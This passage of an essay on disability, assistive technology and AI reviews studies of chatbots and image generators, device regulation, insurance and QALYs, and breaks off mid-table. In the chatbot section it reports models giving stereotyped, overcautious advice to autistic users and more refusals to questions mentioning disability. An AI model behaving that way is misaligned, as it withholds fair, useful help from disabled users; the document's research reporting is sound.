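| Captions that drop stutters | Nobody, but the speaker's words change | Usually the software company | Often not, if someone else runs the captions | It may leave listeners less used to stuttering |
| Ava | Hearing people, who open the app and speak to a phone | The deaf user, if she had other options | Yes | Yes, if it replaces an interpreter she wanted |
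| PRIMA retinal implant | The patient, who has surgery and training | The patient, after medical advice | The glasses come off, but the chip stays | Probably not, if large print and audio remain |
| Walking exoskeleton | The wearer, who learns to walk in it | Sometimes the wearer, sometimes a funder or engineer | Yes, if a wheelchair is at hand | Yes, if it becomes an excuse for leaving out ramps |

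PRIMA changes the body far more than the captions, yet the captions look worse on these questions because the speaker may never learn that software has tidied up her sentence, while the patient can weigh the operation for months and refuse it. How much a tool alters the body is therefore a poor guide to whether it imposes a norm on someone. Most of the objection would disappear if the speaker turned on the same editing for her own podcast, because she would have chosen the goal and could change her mind.

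Ava does well on every question except the last. De Meulder reports anecdotal evidence from some European countries that deaf people increasingly have to rely on speech-to-text software when their allotted interpreting hours run out. She also imagines a day in a deaf person's life that ends in court, where the person has asked for a qualified interpreter but gets an AI translation instead, to save money. The same person welcomed the privacy an app gave them at the doctor's, but using that app in court would mean a worse service.

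One person's choice can also affect other people's options. A deaf academic told De Meulder that AI might finally free deaf people from interpreters, and from the scheduling problems and loss of privacy that come with them, but that saying so in public would "cause a storm". Governments might take such a remark as permission to stop paying for interpreters, and deaf people who read less easily or cannot afford good software would suffer most. Deaf users interviewed in Europe would accept AI for short, spontaneous or one-way exchanges where little is at stake, but wanted a human interpreter for long conversations and for settings such as hospitals and courts.

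Choosing a tool is also weaker evidence that the goal is the person's own when the alternatives are bad. A man who buys an exoskeleton because his office has steps has chosen it in one sense, but his employer largely determined that choice by not providing step-free access. If he still wanted the exoskeleton after the employer put in a lift, there would be little reason to doubt that the goal was his own.

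## Do chatbots and image generators present disability as something to overcome?

Developers of an eye-contact game or a stair-climbing wheelchair choose what it is for. General chatbots and image generators have no specific purpose of this kind, but they can still present disability as something to remove or defeat, even if nobody at the company sees it that way.

A chatbot's language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, so it absorbs what that text usually says about disability. Much of that text is medical, and much of the rest is news stories and films about people who triumph over misfortune. Shew (2024), in *Disability Concerns for Our Collective Futures*, argues that the existing information about disabled people is ableist and was written by non-disabled people. That is too sweeping, since disabled people publish a good deal about their own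 lives. But non-disabled writers outnumber them, and a model asked to write about "a disabled person" tends towards the most common story.

Companies then train the model again by having people compare pairs of answers and adjusting the model to produce more answers like the ones they prefer. If most of these people find an uplifting story about disability pleasant and familiar, the model learns to write uplifting stories. Outsiders can rarely separate the effects of the two stages, but the models' history fits this account. GPT-2, which had only the first kind of training, gave more negative scores to sentences that mentioned disability. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote about it more positively than earlier models. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, think that developers' efforts to remove bias probably explain the change.

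### Stories that end in a cure

In the best-known early study, *I wouldn’t say offensive but* (Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues, 2023), a chatbot wrote stories in which disabled characters were literally cured. The study brought together 56 disabled people in 19 small online groups. A moderator asked the chatbot for a story about, say, a person with disabilities completing a task, and the group discussed the reply and asked follow-up questions. In one story, a man with no legs was tired of people laughing at him, so he became a comedian and was so successful that he could buy two new legs. In others, magical beings reversed a character's disability so that the character could be happy and go on adventures.

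Some stories blamed the body, but in one a man in a wheelchair could not cross the street because there was no ramp, which is the social model's explanation. A little girl then carried him across. Participants objected that characters like him were always waiting for a non-disabled person to rescue them. They also corrected factual errors. When the chatbot wrote that Tom could not play basketball because he was in a wheelchair, they pointed out that wheelchair basketball is an established sport.

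Gadiraju and colleagues showed that one early chatbot readily wrote stories that ended in a cure, but not how common such stories were. They did not report a count, and all six of their opening requests made disability the main fact about the character, which invites a story about disability. Participants rarely called the stories offensive, preferring words like "simplistic" and "inaccurate", and one said that the bot had "a non-disabled mind".

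### From pity to praise

Later models wrote more cheerfully. Bombieri and colleagues asked three of them to write social media posts as a disabled person, or as someone who was autistic, blind, deaf or depressed or had cerebral palsy. They compared these with 1,250 real posts from Reddit forums on the same subjects. Software that rates the tone of a text classed 96% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's posts and 99.7% of GPT-4o mini's as positive, but 53% of the real posts as negative. Another program found signs of depression in 47% of the real posts and in none of GPT-4o mini's, even those it wrote as a depressed person.

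The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers asked the models to introduce themselves, which people usually do cheerfully, whereas many people go to a disability forum because something has gone wrong. One of the six forums was about depression. The choice of words is more informative. "Journey", "grateful", "proud", "inclusion", "victory" and "battle" were typical of the models, while "pain", "doctor", "job" and "school" were typical of the real posts. So the models left out painful impairments and people's trouble with work and money. They also wrote more about careers when they posed as people with no stated disability.

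*Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by changing only the character. Llama 3.3 wrote pairs of stories in Spanish, such as one about a blind person in a work meeting and one about a person with glasses in the same meeting. Phrases about determination were typical of the disabled characters, while phrases about sharing laughs and enjoying the scenery were typical of the others.

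The characters in these stories keep their impairments, so the stories aren't strictly about cure. But they still present disability as something to overcome, and they make the disabled person responsible for overcoming it. Praise of this kind can also come without respect. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes an earlier test in which ChatGPT assessed two CVs that differed only in whether they mentioned disability. ChatGPT often gave excessive compliments to the CV that mentioned disability, while subtly playing down the candidate's experience.

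### Pictures of disability

Image generators' pictures of disability in general tend to look most like their pictures of mobility impairment. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* tested Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3, using each to make 100 pictures from the request "photo of a person with a disability" and the same number for a person with a mobility impairment, a blind person and a deaf person. Software then scored how alike the sets were, with 1 as a perfect match. Stable Diffusion's general pictures scored 0.90 against those of mobility impairment, 0.82 against those of deaf people and 0.81 against those of blind people. DALL·E 3 had a milder form of the same bias, scoring 0.84 for mobility impairment, 0.79 for deaf people and 0.80 for blind people.

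The researchers also generated pictures of people with depression, anxiety disorders and bipolar disorder. Three non-disabled raters chose the more negative picture in each pair. When a pair compared one of these conditions with a physical or sensory disability, they chose the mental health condition in 46 of 48 judgements for Stable Diffusion and 41 of 48 for DALL·E 3. A picture of depression can be expected to look somewhat gloomy, but DALL·E 3 often added a dark room and an isolated figure.

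DALL·E 3's developer had put more work into safeguards than Stable Diffusion's, yet the raters found DALL·E 3's pictures of mental conditions more negative in 66 of 93 judgements. The researchers suggest that measures meant to make pictures more varied may have added stereotyped details. That is possible, but the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the safeguards. An automatic analysis rated Stable Diffusion's pictures as more negative, apparently because it did not detect the dark rooms in DALL·E 3's. None of this is direct evidence that the models present disability as something to cure, since a picture can make someone look pitiable without implying that they need a cure.

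### Can AI correct ableist language?

Software might be able to fix the problem if it were mainly one of wording. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) tested GPT-4o on seven short stories it had written, each about a person with a different kind of disability doing a job or task. For each disability, the researchers kept generating stories until at least two of three readers with that disability found ableism in one. The ableism was usually subtle. In one story, a blind woman feels "a sense of accomplishment" as her coffee brews. A third of participants thought this line was ableist because it treats an everyday task as a feat.

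A group of 110 disabled people marked the ableist phrases, explained what was wrong and rewrote the sentences. They often disagreed about which sentences were ableist. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement ranged from 0.18 for the story about reduced mobility to 0.40 for the one about learning disability. The researchers merged their comments into one set per story, and GPT-4o produced another set. More than 100 other disabled people then judged both sets, believing that AI had written both.

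These judges agreed with the two sets equally often, about 72% of the time. Overall, 44% preferred the AI's set, 23% preferred the human one and 33% had no preference. They liked the AI's plain, consistent explanations. They found the human comments more perceptive but wordy, with corrections that did not always match the explanations.

That is a good result for GPT-4o, but the human set combined many people's remarks, which GPT-4o had summarised and the researchers had then edited. A single disabled editor would probably have been more consistent. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), by contrast, found that AI explanations of ableism lacked nuance and sounded judgemental. It used short social media comments instead of stories, so both studies may be right about their own material.

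GPT-4o also corrected too much. One judge complained that it had removed a character's deafness and, with it, much of the story's point. Deleting disability to avoid offence makes it invisible, which is close to what critics of cure object to. Other judges, from the group with mental health conditions, said that softening the language hid what people go through.

Correcting the wording of an answer can also leave its substance unchanged. A checker for ableist language would not flag "It's fine to stay at home and rest", but the answer could still be a problem if a chatbot gave it mainly to disabled people.

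### What changes when a user mentions autism

There is some evidence that chatbots answer disabled people's questions less well. Bombieri and colleagues cite Panda and colleagues, who found more factual errors, stereotypes and refusals in answers to questions that mentioned disability than in answers to neutral ones. But none of these studies tested a chatbot on a medical decision, such as whether a deaf toddler should have a cochlear implant, where presenting deafness as something to cure could matter a great deal.

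Autistic people already ask chatbots how to handle colleagues, friends and dates, and some mention their autism in the hope of a more relevant answer. The most thorough test of chatbot advice, *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), measured how mentioning autism changes the answers.

The researchers began with 12 common stereotypes, including that autistic people are introverted, obsessive, dangerous, unemotional or uninterested in romance. For each, they wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options. For introversion, the choice was whether to join colleagues for drinks after a draining day or go home and rest. Six models then wrote variations, which made 120 dilemmas per stereotype.

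Each model answered every dilemma ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of about 345,000 answers. The user said "I am autistic" or something similar, claimed the stereotyped trait, claimed its opposite, or gave no description. The two trait conditions checked that the dilemmas worked. If a model gave introverts and extroverts the same advice about drinks, its answers could not show whether it treated autistic people as introverts. The traits changed the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype.

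Mentioning autism changed the advice in 36 of the 72 cases, compared with about four expected by chance. The largest changes were towards caution. The table shows the percentage of answers that recommended the cautious option, without and then with a mention of autism.

| Model | Decline the invitation | Stick with a favourite | Hold back from romance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16 → 74 | 62 → 93 | 39 → 57 |
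| DeepSeek-V3 | 34 → 61 | 20 → 73 | 24 → 30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40 → 74 | 64 → 95 | 29 → 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37 → 77 | 59 → 94 | 29 → 46 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 → 84 | 24 → 79 | 49 → 69 |
| Qwen3 235B | 44 → 75 | 23 → 60 | 33 → 40 |

Only one of these changes, Gemini's on romance, was small enough to be due to chance. Six companies in the United States and China trained these models, so the cause is more likely to be data and methods they share than any one company's decision. Mentioning autism made little difference to advice about honesty, criticising others or tackling an intellectually hard task.

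The models date from 2024 and 2025, and some were their makers' smaller, cheaper versions. Companies have since released much stronger ones, so the percentages do not describe the chatbots that people use in late 2026. The results of the studies of posts, pictures and ableist language are out of date for the same reason. Newer models may no longer present disability as something to overcome, or they may do it less obviously, as happened when cheerful stories replaced sad ones. Researchers could find out by giving newer models the same dilemmas.

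Stereotypes explain only part of the change. If a model treated autistic users as introverts, mentioning autism should change its advice most in the same dilemmas where mentioning introversion does. This was roughly true of invitations for some models, but the match was weak overall. In the dilemmas about danger, the two effects went in opposite directions for DeepSeek-V3. It advised users who called themselves dangerous to confront someone more often than users who called themselves calm (69% against 62%), but advised autistic users to do so less often than users who said nothing about themselves (57% against 67%). Wohn and colleagues suggest that the models may also treat autism as a reason for caution in general, or give the answer they have learned an autistic person is likely to want.

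### Cautious advice and typical advice

The differences in the table are not necessarily errors, because the first number in each pair may not be the right answer. When tired users did not mention autism, Claude 3.5 Haiku advised them to go out in 84% of cases, which is not obviously good advice for anyone. Treating that as the standard would be a normalcy assumption, since it takes the answer given to people who don't mention autism as correct for everybody. A user who mentions autism presumably also wants the chatbot to take it into account.

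Wohn and colleagues therefore showed examples of the results to 11 autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65. One was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, and feared such advice could do real damage. Another thought the same answer made some sense. A third valued the caution because she did not want anyone to push her into burnout. Several liked that answers to autistic users were more specific and gave concrete steps, though others found it condescending to assume they needed the extra help. Only one said they would not mention autism when asking for advice. One man said an answer read like "neurotypical advice for autistics" but still saw some value in it.

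Some participants viewed the cautious advice more favorably after reading the model's reason for it, which was often the user's comfort. But the models had to state their decision before their reason, so a considerate reason is weak evidence of what produced the decision.

Participants also noticed that, in some examples, the model praised non-autistic users for standing out but urged autistic users to blend in, which amounts to advice to mask. Earlier research that Wohn and colleagues cite found a similar problem in a chatbot's advice about communication at work. Autistic workers liked the chatbot more than a human adviser, but specialists warned that its answers often assumed a neurotypical point of view.

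Advice to blend in treats autistic behaviour as a fault to hide, and its goal resembles that of tools that train autistic people to look typical. Advice to stay at home doesn't suggest a cure and can even sound like acceptance, but it may rely just as heavily on a stereotype, that autistic people are too fragile for company. A developer could therefore remove all the cure language from a chatbot and easily end up with one that advises autistic people to stay at home.

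Advice to go out and advice to stay in could each be right. Suppose an autistic woman asks a chatbot whether to go to a colleague's leaving drinks. If she has been out three nights running and is exhausted, she should probably rest. If she likes her colleagues but cannot bear loud music, she could go for the first half hour, before the bar fills up, or invite the colleague to lunch. If she turns down every invitation because she expects to say something wrong, and is lonely as a result, encouragement would help her more than permission to stay in. The chatbot cannot tell which case applies from her diagnosis, but it could find out by asking what puts her off.

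Participants similarly wanted to describe their own traits and aims instead of relying on the word "autistic", and to compare answers with and without it. Wohn and colleagues add that a slider could let users choose between more comforting and more adventurous advice. All of this takes effort, and someone who asks a chatbot for help after a draining day may not want to answer five questions first and may not know where to set the slider. For most invitations to drinks, the chatbot could ask one short question before answering as a reasonable compromise.

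## Why do developers so often choose cure as the goal?

A company that makes health software needs permission to make medical claims, someone to pay for the product, and investors or grants to keep it going until the product earns money. To get each of these, it usually has to name a condition and show that its product acts on that condition. These demands push developers towards treatment even if nobody in the company regards disability as a defect. They rarely require a complete cure, because regulators and insurers also accept relief of symptoms.

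### What the law counts as a medical device

In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for certain purposes. The statute, in govinfo's *Definitions; generally*, lists the diagnosis of "disease or other conditions" and the "cure, mitigation, treatment, or prevention of disease". It also covers products meant to affect the structure or any function of the body. The EU's definition, unlike the American one, names "compensation for" a disability as a medical purpose. Compensation helps a person do something without removing the impairment. The Luxembourg government's guide, santesecu.public.lu's *Medical devices*, gives crutches, hearing aids and wheelchairs as examples.

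The difference matters less in practice than on paper, because American regulators also treat wheelchairs and hearing aids as devices. Neither definition easily covers products that change someone other than the disabled person. A company could sell an eye-contact game like Nazarati as a device by claiming that it treats autism. It probably could not do the same with NeuroBridge, because NeuroBridge trains non-autistic people, who have no condition to treat.

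Staying outside device law saves a developer the cost of a clinical trial, but it can rule out insurance coverage for the product. In *Prescription Digital Therapy*, the American insurer Cigna does not count software that only informs people or promotes wellness as a prescription therapy, because such programs "do not treat diseases". A developer who describes an app as help with living as an autistic person therefore avoids the regulator but loses a possible source of income.

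### How a video game became a treatment

EndeavorRx is a game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a condition marked by inattention, restlessness or both. The child tilts a tablet to steer and taps some targets while ignoring others. An algorithm keeps adjusting the difficulty so the child has to beat their own past performance. After about 25 minutes the game locks until the next day.

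Akili, the game's maker, applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in April 2020. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced by Innolitics as *DEN200026*, the game is meant to improve attention "as measured by computer-based testing" in children aged 8 to 12. That wording follows the main trial, which measured success with the Test of Variables of Attention (TOVA). In this test, a child responds to some shapes on a screen and ignores others, and software compares the child's results with those of typical children.

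The researchers screened 857 children and turned away more than half, mostly because they did too well on a computer test to qualify. Of the 348 who took part, 180 played EndeavorRx for four weeks and 168 played a game with similar rewards but without the adaptive algorithm. The average score on the computer test rose by 0.93 in the EndeavorRx group and by 0.03 in the other, but there was no statistically significant difference between the groups on seven scales that parents or clinicians filled in.

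The FDA authorised the game that June. Its summary states that across all five of Akili's studies, 34.5% of the children who used EndeavorRx "moved into the normative range" on at least one objective measure of attention, which the agency called clinically meaningful. As with the Gait Deviation Index, success here means getting closer to typical children. The figure is also generous, because a child had to reach that range on only one measure, and some would have done so on a good day without the game. On the main trial's test, only 11% of the EndeavorRx group finished with a score of zero or above, according to Innolitics' record of a later application.

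The summary's "patient perspectives" section is mostly market research with caregivers, doctors and insurers. One pilot study, of 19 children with both autism and ADHD, did ask the children whether the game had improved their ability to pay attention. Eight of the 11 who played EndeavorRx said yes, as did four of the eight who played the other game. In asking this, the researchers assumed that attention was what the children wanted to improve.

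*In search of a cure, we lose out on care*, Wang's essay for the AI Now Institute, names the game EndeavorRx among the products of a system that assumes cure. Wang argues that when the FDA weighs risks against benefits, it assumes a cure might be good enough to justify the risks. That overstates what the agency requires. In its summary, the FDA warns that the game may not help with behaviour such as hyperactivity and tells families not to use it in place of medication. Michelle Colder Carras, a Johns Hopkins researcher who had no connection with Akili, the game's maker, made a narrower and better criticism in PsychiatryOnline in 2020. She warned that the FDA's benchmarks for marketing a product differ from what doctors and parents might consider important.

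Akili's choice of goal also made it easier for other companies to pursue the same one. In *Classification of the Digital Therapy Device for Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* (2024), the FDA added the category it had created for EndeavorRx to its regulations. A competitor can now get clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It must also test the product with "a validated measure" of how well it treats ADHD or one of its symptoms. Lumos Labs, which is best known for brain-training games, had a product cleared in the same category in June 2025. A developer whose software helped children feel less ashamed at school would first have to persuade the FDA that this counts as therapy for ADHD.

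### What happened when Akili looked for buyers

FDA authorisation brought Akili little money. The company earned $323,000 from prescriptions in 2022, according to pharmaphorum's *Akili exits the prescription DTx market, slashing staff*. BioPharma Dive reports that it struggled to find insurers who would pay, and that in 2023 it earned $523,000 from prescriptions and lost $59.5 million overall. Akili turned to selling an adult version without a prescription, which brought in $1.2 million in 2023. In 2024 the company agreed to a sale for about $34 million.

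Selling to the user changed what the company advertised. *Improve your focus, game changing results*, the sales page for the adult version, EndeavorOTC, mentions finishing projects on time and keeping track of keys and wallets. In the company's study, 54% of users said they had got better at keeping track of these items. Self-reports are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but adults with ADHD complain about losing their keys rather than about a low TOVA score.

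Payment has since become a little easier. In 2026, Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, extended its payments for digital mental health treatment to the category that EndeavorRx created, according to CMS's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary CY 2026*. This helps few children, because Medicare covers few of them. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Rhode Island (2026) still excludes EndeavorRx from its private Medicare plans for lack of evidence.

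Canvas Dx, an AI program that helps doctors diagnose autism in children aged 18 months to six years, has also had a mixed reception. Sohail (2024) reports in *Cognoa Launches First State Medicaid Program to Cover AI-Powered Autism Diagnostic* that Wyoming's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, agreed to pay for it. But the insurer Premera (2026) classes it as "investigational", despite its FDA clearance.

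### Why insurers pay for treatment but not for ramps

American insurers generally pay only for what is "medically necessary". Definitions vary, but the service usually has to diagnose or treat a health condition and meet accepted medical standards. Under Blue Cross Blue Shield of Mississippi's *Digital Health Technologies for Attention Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, for example, anything not yet accepted as good medical practice is considered investigative and therefore unnecessary.

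The Medicaid insurer Louisiana Healthcare Connections applies this to ADHD in its policy *Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder Assessment and Treatment* (2026). It considers drugs and behaviour modification medically necessary, but not changes to the classroom, because it does not class them as a medical intervention. Yet the same policy cites advice from American paediatricians that educational support is a vital part of treatment. The insurer also refuses to pay for EndeavorRx, but because the evidence is insufficient. Akili could in principle overcome that objection with a better trial, but no trial could overcome the objection to classroom changes, because it does not depend on whether they help.

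The insurer has a defence, since American schools have their own legal duty to support disabled pupils and a health insurer cannot pay for everything that helps people. Still, the result is that treatment and accommodation come out of different budgets, so a developer who wants to sell through doctors has to build something that counts as treatment.

Medicare's rules for adults favour accommodations that can be described in medical terms. In 2024 it set a payment of about $91,000 for a walking exoskeleton, which it classes as a brace, but it does not pay for a ramp to the same person's front door. It does pay for some accommodations, such as devices that speak for people who cannot, because it counts them as medical equipment. Many state Medicaid programmes pay for ramps, but through special schemes that often have waiting lists.

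### How a QALY values a cure

Many countries' health services compare treatments by counting quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with an illness or impairment counts for less. How much less usually depends on surveys in which members of the public judge how bad various states of health would be.

Suppose Maria uses a wheelchair and her QALY weight is 0.6. She and a non-disabled woman both develop a cancer that would soon kill them, and a drug would give each of them ten more years. The drug produces 10 QALYs for the non-disabled woman and 6 for Maria. If it costs £240,000, the price per QALY is £24,000 for the non-disabled woman and £40,000 for Maria. A health service that pays up to £30,000 per QALY would fund the drug for the non-disabled woman but not for Maria.

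Now suppose that Maria never had cancer and that a new implant would let her walk for the next ten years. Her quality-of-life weight would rise from 0.6 to 1, producing 4 QALYs. A lower starting weight would increase the calculated value of the implant and reduce that of the cancer treatment.

| Maria's weight | Ten more years of life | Ten years of walking | Most the service would pay for the implant |
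|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 QALYs | 6 QALYs | £180,000 |
| 0.6 | 6 QALYs | 4 QALYs | £120,000 |
| 0.9 | 9 QALYs | 1 QALY | £30,000 |
| 1 | 10 QALYs | 0 QALYs | £0 |

The worse the public imagines Maria's life to be, the more a company can charge for ending her impairment and the less her survival is worth in the arithmetic. The bottom row shows a problem for her defenders too. If they insist that her life is as good as anyone's, her cancer treatment is valued in full, but the arithmetic gives no reason to pay for an implant she might want. Peter Ubel, an American doctor who studies health decisions, and his colleagues described this dilemma around 2000.

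Accommodations can also produce QALYs, but the usual questionnaires make this harder. EQ-5D, the most widely used, includes a question about problems walking about. A lift in Maria's building might improve her answers about everyday activities and her mood, but she would still have to report that she cannot walk.

Health economists reply that agencies normally judge a drug for all the patients who need it and do not work out a separate price for wheelchair users. This answers the cancer example in most real cases, but not when the illness itself is disabling, as with a drug that extends the lives of people with muscular dystrophy. The economists also point out that a measure without quality weights would not count pain relief as a benefit, which would hurt many disabled people.

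Some economists have changed the formula. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American body that assesses drug prices, also reports a measure that weights every added year at 0.851, whoever lives it. The cancer drug would then be worth 8.5 for both women. In 2020, Anirban Basu and colleagues proposed counting added years and better quality separately, so that ten more years count as ten for everyone. Both methods are better than the ordinary QALY because they remove the penalty on Maria's survival and still give credit for the implant. However, that credit still depends on how bad other people think it is to use a wheelchair.

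A 2024 American rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Value assessment methods* (2024), deals with the same half of the problem. It bars organisations that receive federal health funding from using any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny people services or give them unequal access. The rule would stop a hospital from ranking Maria's ten years below the other woman's. It does not cover the value of cures, so a low weight could still justify a high price for the implant.

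The rule's future is uncertain. Texas and other states sued mainly over separate provisions on serving disabled people in the community instead of in institutions, but according to the *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), they asked the court to strike down the whole rule. AJMC's *DOJ Abandons Olmstead Defense as Texas v Kennedy Advances* (2026) reports that the government stopped defending the community provisions and by August 2026 was effectively on the same side as the three states still suing. The states and the government asked for a final judgment on 1 September. Congress's restrictions on Medicare's use of QALYs do not depend on the case.

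Some disability groups fear that AI will spread the use of QALYs. *The AI Boom in Healthcare*, from the American disability health organisation AAHD, warns that systems trained on data containing QALYs could apply them automatically when insurers decide what to cover. The warning is speculative, but patients would find it harder to challenge a QALY weighting hidden inside a model than one printed in a policy.

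### Grants, fundraising and promises to end disease

Research funders often allocate money by diagnosis. Liz Pellicano and colleagues reported in 2014 that 56% of British funding for autism research went to biology, the brain and cognition, 18% to treatments, 5% to services and about 1% to autistic people's place in society. Newer programmes follow the same pattern. In September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health announced about $50 million for its Autism Data Science Initiative, which uses large datasets mainly to look for causes of autism. An engineer seeking a grant for a sociable robot therefore has a reason to present it as autism therapy.

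Charities also talk about cures, because donors like problems that can be solved. For more than forty years the American comedian Jerry Lewis hosted a telethon for muscular dystrophy that presented disabled children as waiting for a cure. The money paid for wheelchairs and clinics as well as research. Disabled adults who had been poster children later protested against the broadcasts. Fundraisers can change their message under such pressure. Autism Speaks, the largest American autism charity, dropped the word "cure" from its mission statement in 2016.

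Leaders of AI companies make much bigger promises. In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI would cure diseases, including cancers and heart disease, "at an unprecedented rate". That April Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said on American television that the end of disease was "within reach", perhaps within a decade or so. In October OpenAI's charitable foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI.

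Most of these promises concern illnesses that kill people, and critics of curative framing don't object to curing cancer. Deafness and autism are different, since neither is fatal in itself and many people regard them as part of who they are. Some conditions are both fatal and disabling, such as the motor neurone disease that took Casey Harrell's speech.

The promises become more contentious when speakers move from one kind of condition to the other without saying so. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic moved from infectious disease, cancer and Alzheimer's to mental illness, then suggested that AI might eventually help restructure the brains of people with some intellectual disabilities. Elon Musk said in 2019 that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, could "solve" a range of brain diseases, and gave autism as his first example. A general promise to end "all disease" leaves listeners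 to decide whether it includes such conditions, though on Boorse's definition of disease it would include deafness.

Speeches like these are mostly about drugs and biology, and they probably have little direct effect on someone designing a captioning app. They may influence investors more, who hear that AI's great purpose in medicine is to make conditions disappear and then compare that with a proposal for better captions.

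### What the UN convention requires

The main legal counterweight is the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006. It binds the governments that have ratified it but does not directly bind companies. Nearly every country has ratified it, but the United States, where many of the largest AI companies are based, has not. Bariffi explains that in some countries the convention becomes part of national law on ratification, while in others parliament must first pass a law.

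Several of its duties are relevant to what developers build. Governments must promote research into assistive technology, make services and technologies accessible, consult disabled people about decisions that affect them, and protect people from medical experiments they haven't consented to. Disabled adults keep the legal right to make their own decisions, with support if they need it. A disabled child like Ahmed has the right to express his views and to have help doing so.

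The convention allows treatment and obliges governments to provide health care and rehabilitation, including services that prevent further disability. It therefore gives no grounds to ban an eye-contact game, but people can use it to object if a government pays for such games and neglects accessible schools.

Two reports by successive UN Special Rapporteurs on disability, who are independent experts, apply the convention to medicine and AI. According to Bariffi's summary, Catalina Devandas-Aguilar's 2020 report warned that ableism still shapes medical and scientific advances by treating disability as a deficit to prevent or eliminate. Gerard Quinn's 2021 report urged governments and companies to involve disabled people in developing AI. Neither report is legally binding, but campaigners and courts may cite them when they interpret the convention.

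Legal scholars disagree about whether brain implants and similar devices call for new rights. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno have proposed explicit protection for mental privacy and for control over one's own mind, while Christoph Bublitz argues that existing human rights law already covers this. Bariffi would apply the disability convention and extend public oversight to private trials such as Neuralink's. He says governments would first have to settle a conflict between the convention, which never accepts disability as a reason to detain someone, and older treaties, which allow compulsory psychiatric treatment in some circumstances. Until they do, a doctor could rely on one treaty to impose a mood-altering device that a person has a right to refuse under another.

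## Does being treated as a defect harm disabled people?

Critics of curative products say that these products hurt their users. This is a claim about cause and effect, and it has four links:

1. A product presents a trait as a defect.
2. Users, or the people around them, come to see the trait that way.
3. Users hide the trait, give up the product or think less of themselves.
4. Their health or opportunities suffer.

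Suppose Priya, an autistic accountant, installs an app that tracks her gaze on video calls and shows a red warning whenever she looks away from the screen. Her manager notices the warnings and starts to think she is inattentive. Priya forces herself to stare at the camera, and by Friday she is exhausted. Each step is plausible, but any of them might not happen. Priya might find the warnings silly, or her manager might not care where she looks. She might also have already been staring at cameras for years, in which case the app did not start the habit.

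### What the 2025 review of harms counted

Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025), in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, reviewed 76 papers from 2019 to 2023, nearly all from computing conferences and journals. They picked out passages in which a disabled participant or a researcher linked an AI system to disabled people's well-being. They matched each passage to a list of harms that Shelby and colleagues drew up in 2023 for marginalised groups in general. They identified 175 instances of harm and grouped them into 48 patterns.

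Three of the patterns were missing from the earlier list. In the first, some users cannot check what a system tells them, as when a blind person relies on software to describe a photograph. In the second, some organisations rush to adopt assistive technology and weaken the support people already had. The third is "legitimization of the medical model". Wang and colleagues argue that systems built on this model force disabled people to see themselves as inferior, abnormal and in need of fixing.

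That argument covers the first two links of the chain, and the review supports the first much better than the second. Software that looks for "abnormal" behaviour plainly treats the behaviour as a defect. But Wang and colleagues rely on other scholars' arguments for the effect on how people see themselves. Many of the harms in their tables come with a quotation from a disabled person, but they illustrate this one with a sentence from the AI Now Institute's 2019 report. They also discuss the medical model under alienation, one of the older categories, so the new category is partly a new name for a harm that the earlier list could already cover.

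Coding of this kind can show that people have reported a type of harm, but not how often it happens. One researcher labelled all the passages, and because the papers rarely named a category of harm, the labels depend on that person's interpretation. The team chose not to seek agreement on the labels because they considered conflicting readings informative. Some instances came from imagined scenarios instead of working systems. The search terms included "harm" and "bias", which would miss most papers about products that people liked. Wang and colleagues warn against treating their counts as real-world frequencies, and note that use of consumer AI has grown greatly since the papers appeared.

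The testimony in the review also suggests that people might feel defective because ordinary software doesn't work for them. One wheelchair user said that a laptop's face login recognised their cat but not them. A person with Tourette's syndrome, which causes involuntary movements and sounds, said that Zoom's repeated prompts to unmute reminded them of how "weird" they were. Neither product was meant to correct anybody. Systems that worked badly or not at all for disabled people were the most common type of harm, with 28 of the 175 instances. Such failures may therefore make more disabled people feel defective than software designed to change them does.

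### How bionic limbs change onlookers' opinions

Psychologists can test the second link by experiment, at least for onlookers. They often measure stereotypes by how well-meaning a group seems (warmth) and how able it seems to act on its intentions (competence). People typically rate those with physical disabilities as warm but incompetent. The theory behind these scales predicts that people who hold this pitying stereotype will offer disabled people help but also ignore them or leave them out.

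Corrective technology does not always stigmatise its users. In *Disabled or Cyborg?*, Meyer and Asbrock (2018) found that people think better of someone who wears it. They asked 314 adults in Europe and the United States how people in their country see ten social groups. The table shows how far the average ratings for three groups differed from those for people with physical disabilities in general, on a five-point scale.

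| Group | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| People with physical disabilities who wear bionic prostheses | +0.98 | +0.16 |
| Able-bodied people | +1.29 | +0.12 |
| "Cyborgs" | +0.72 | −1.21 |

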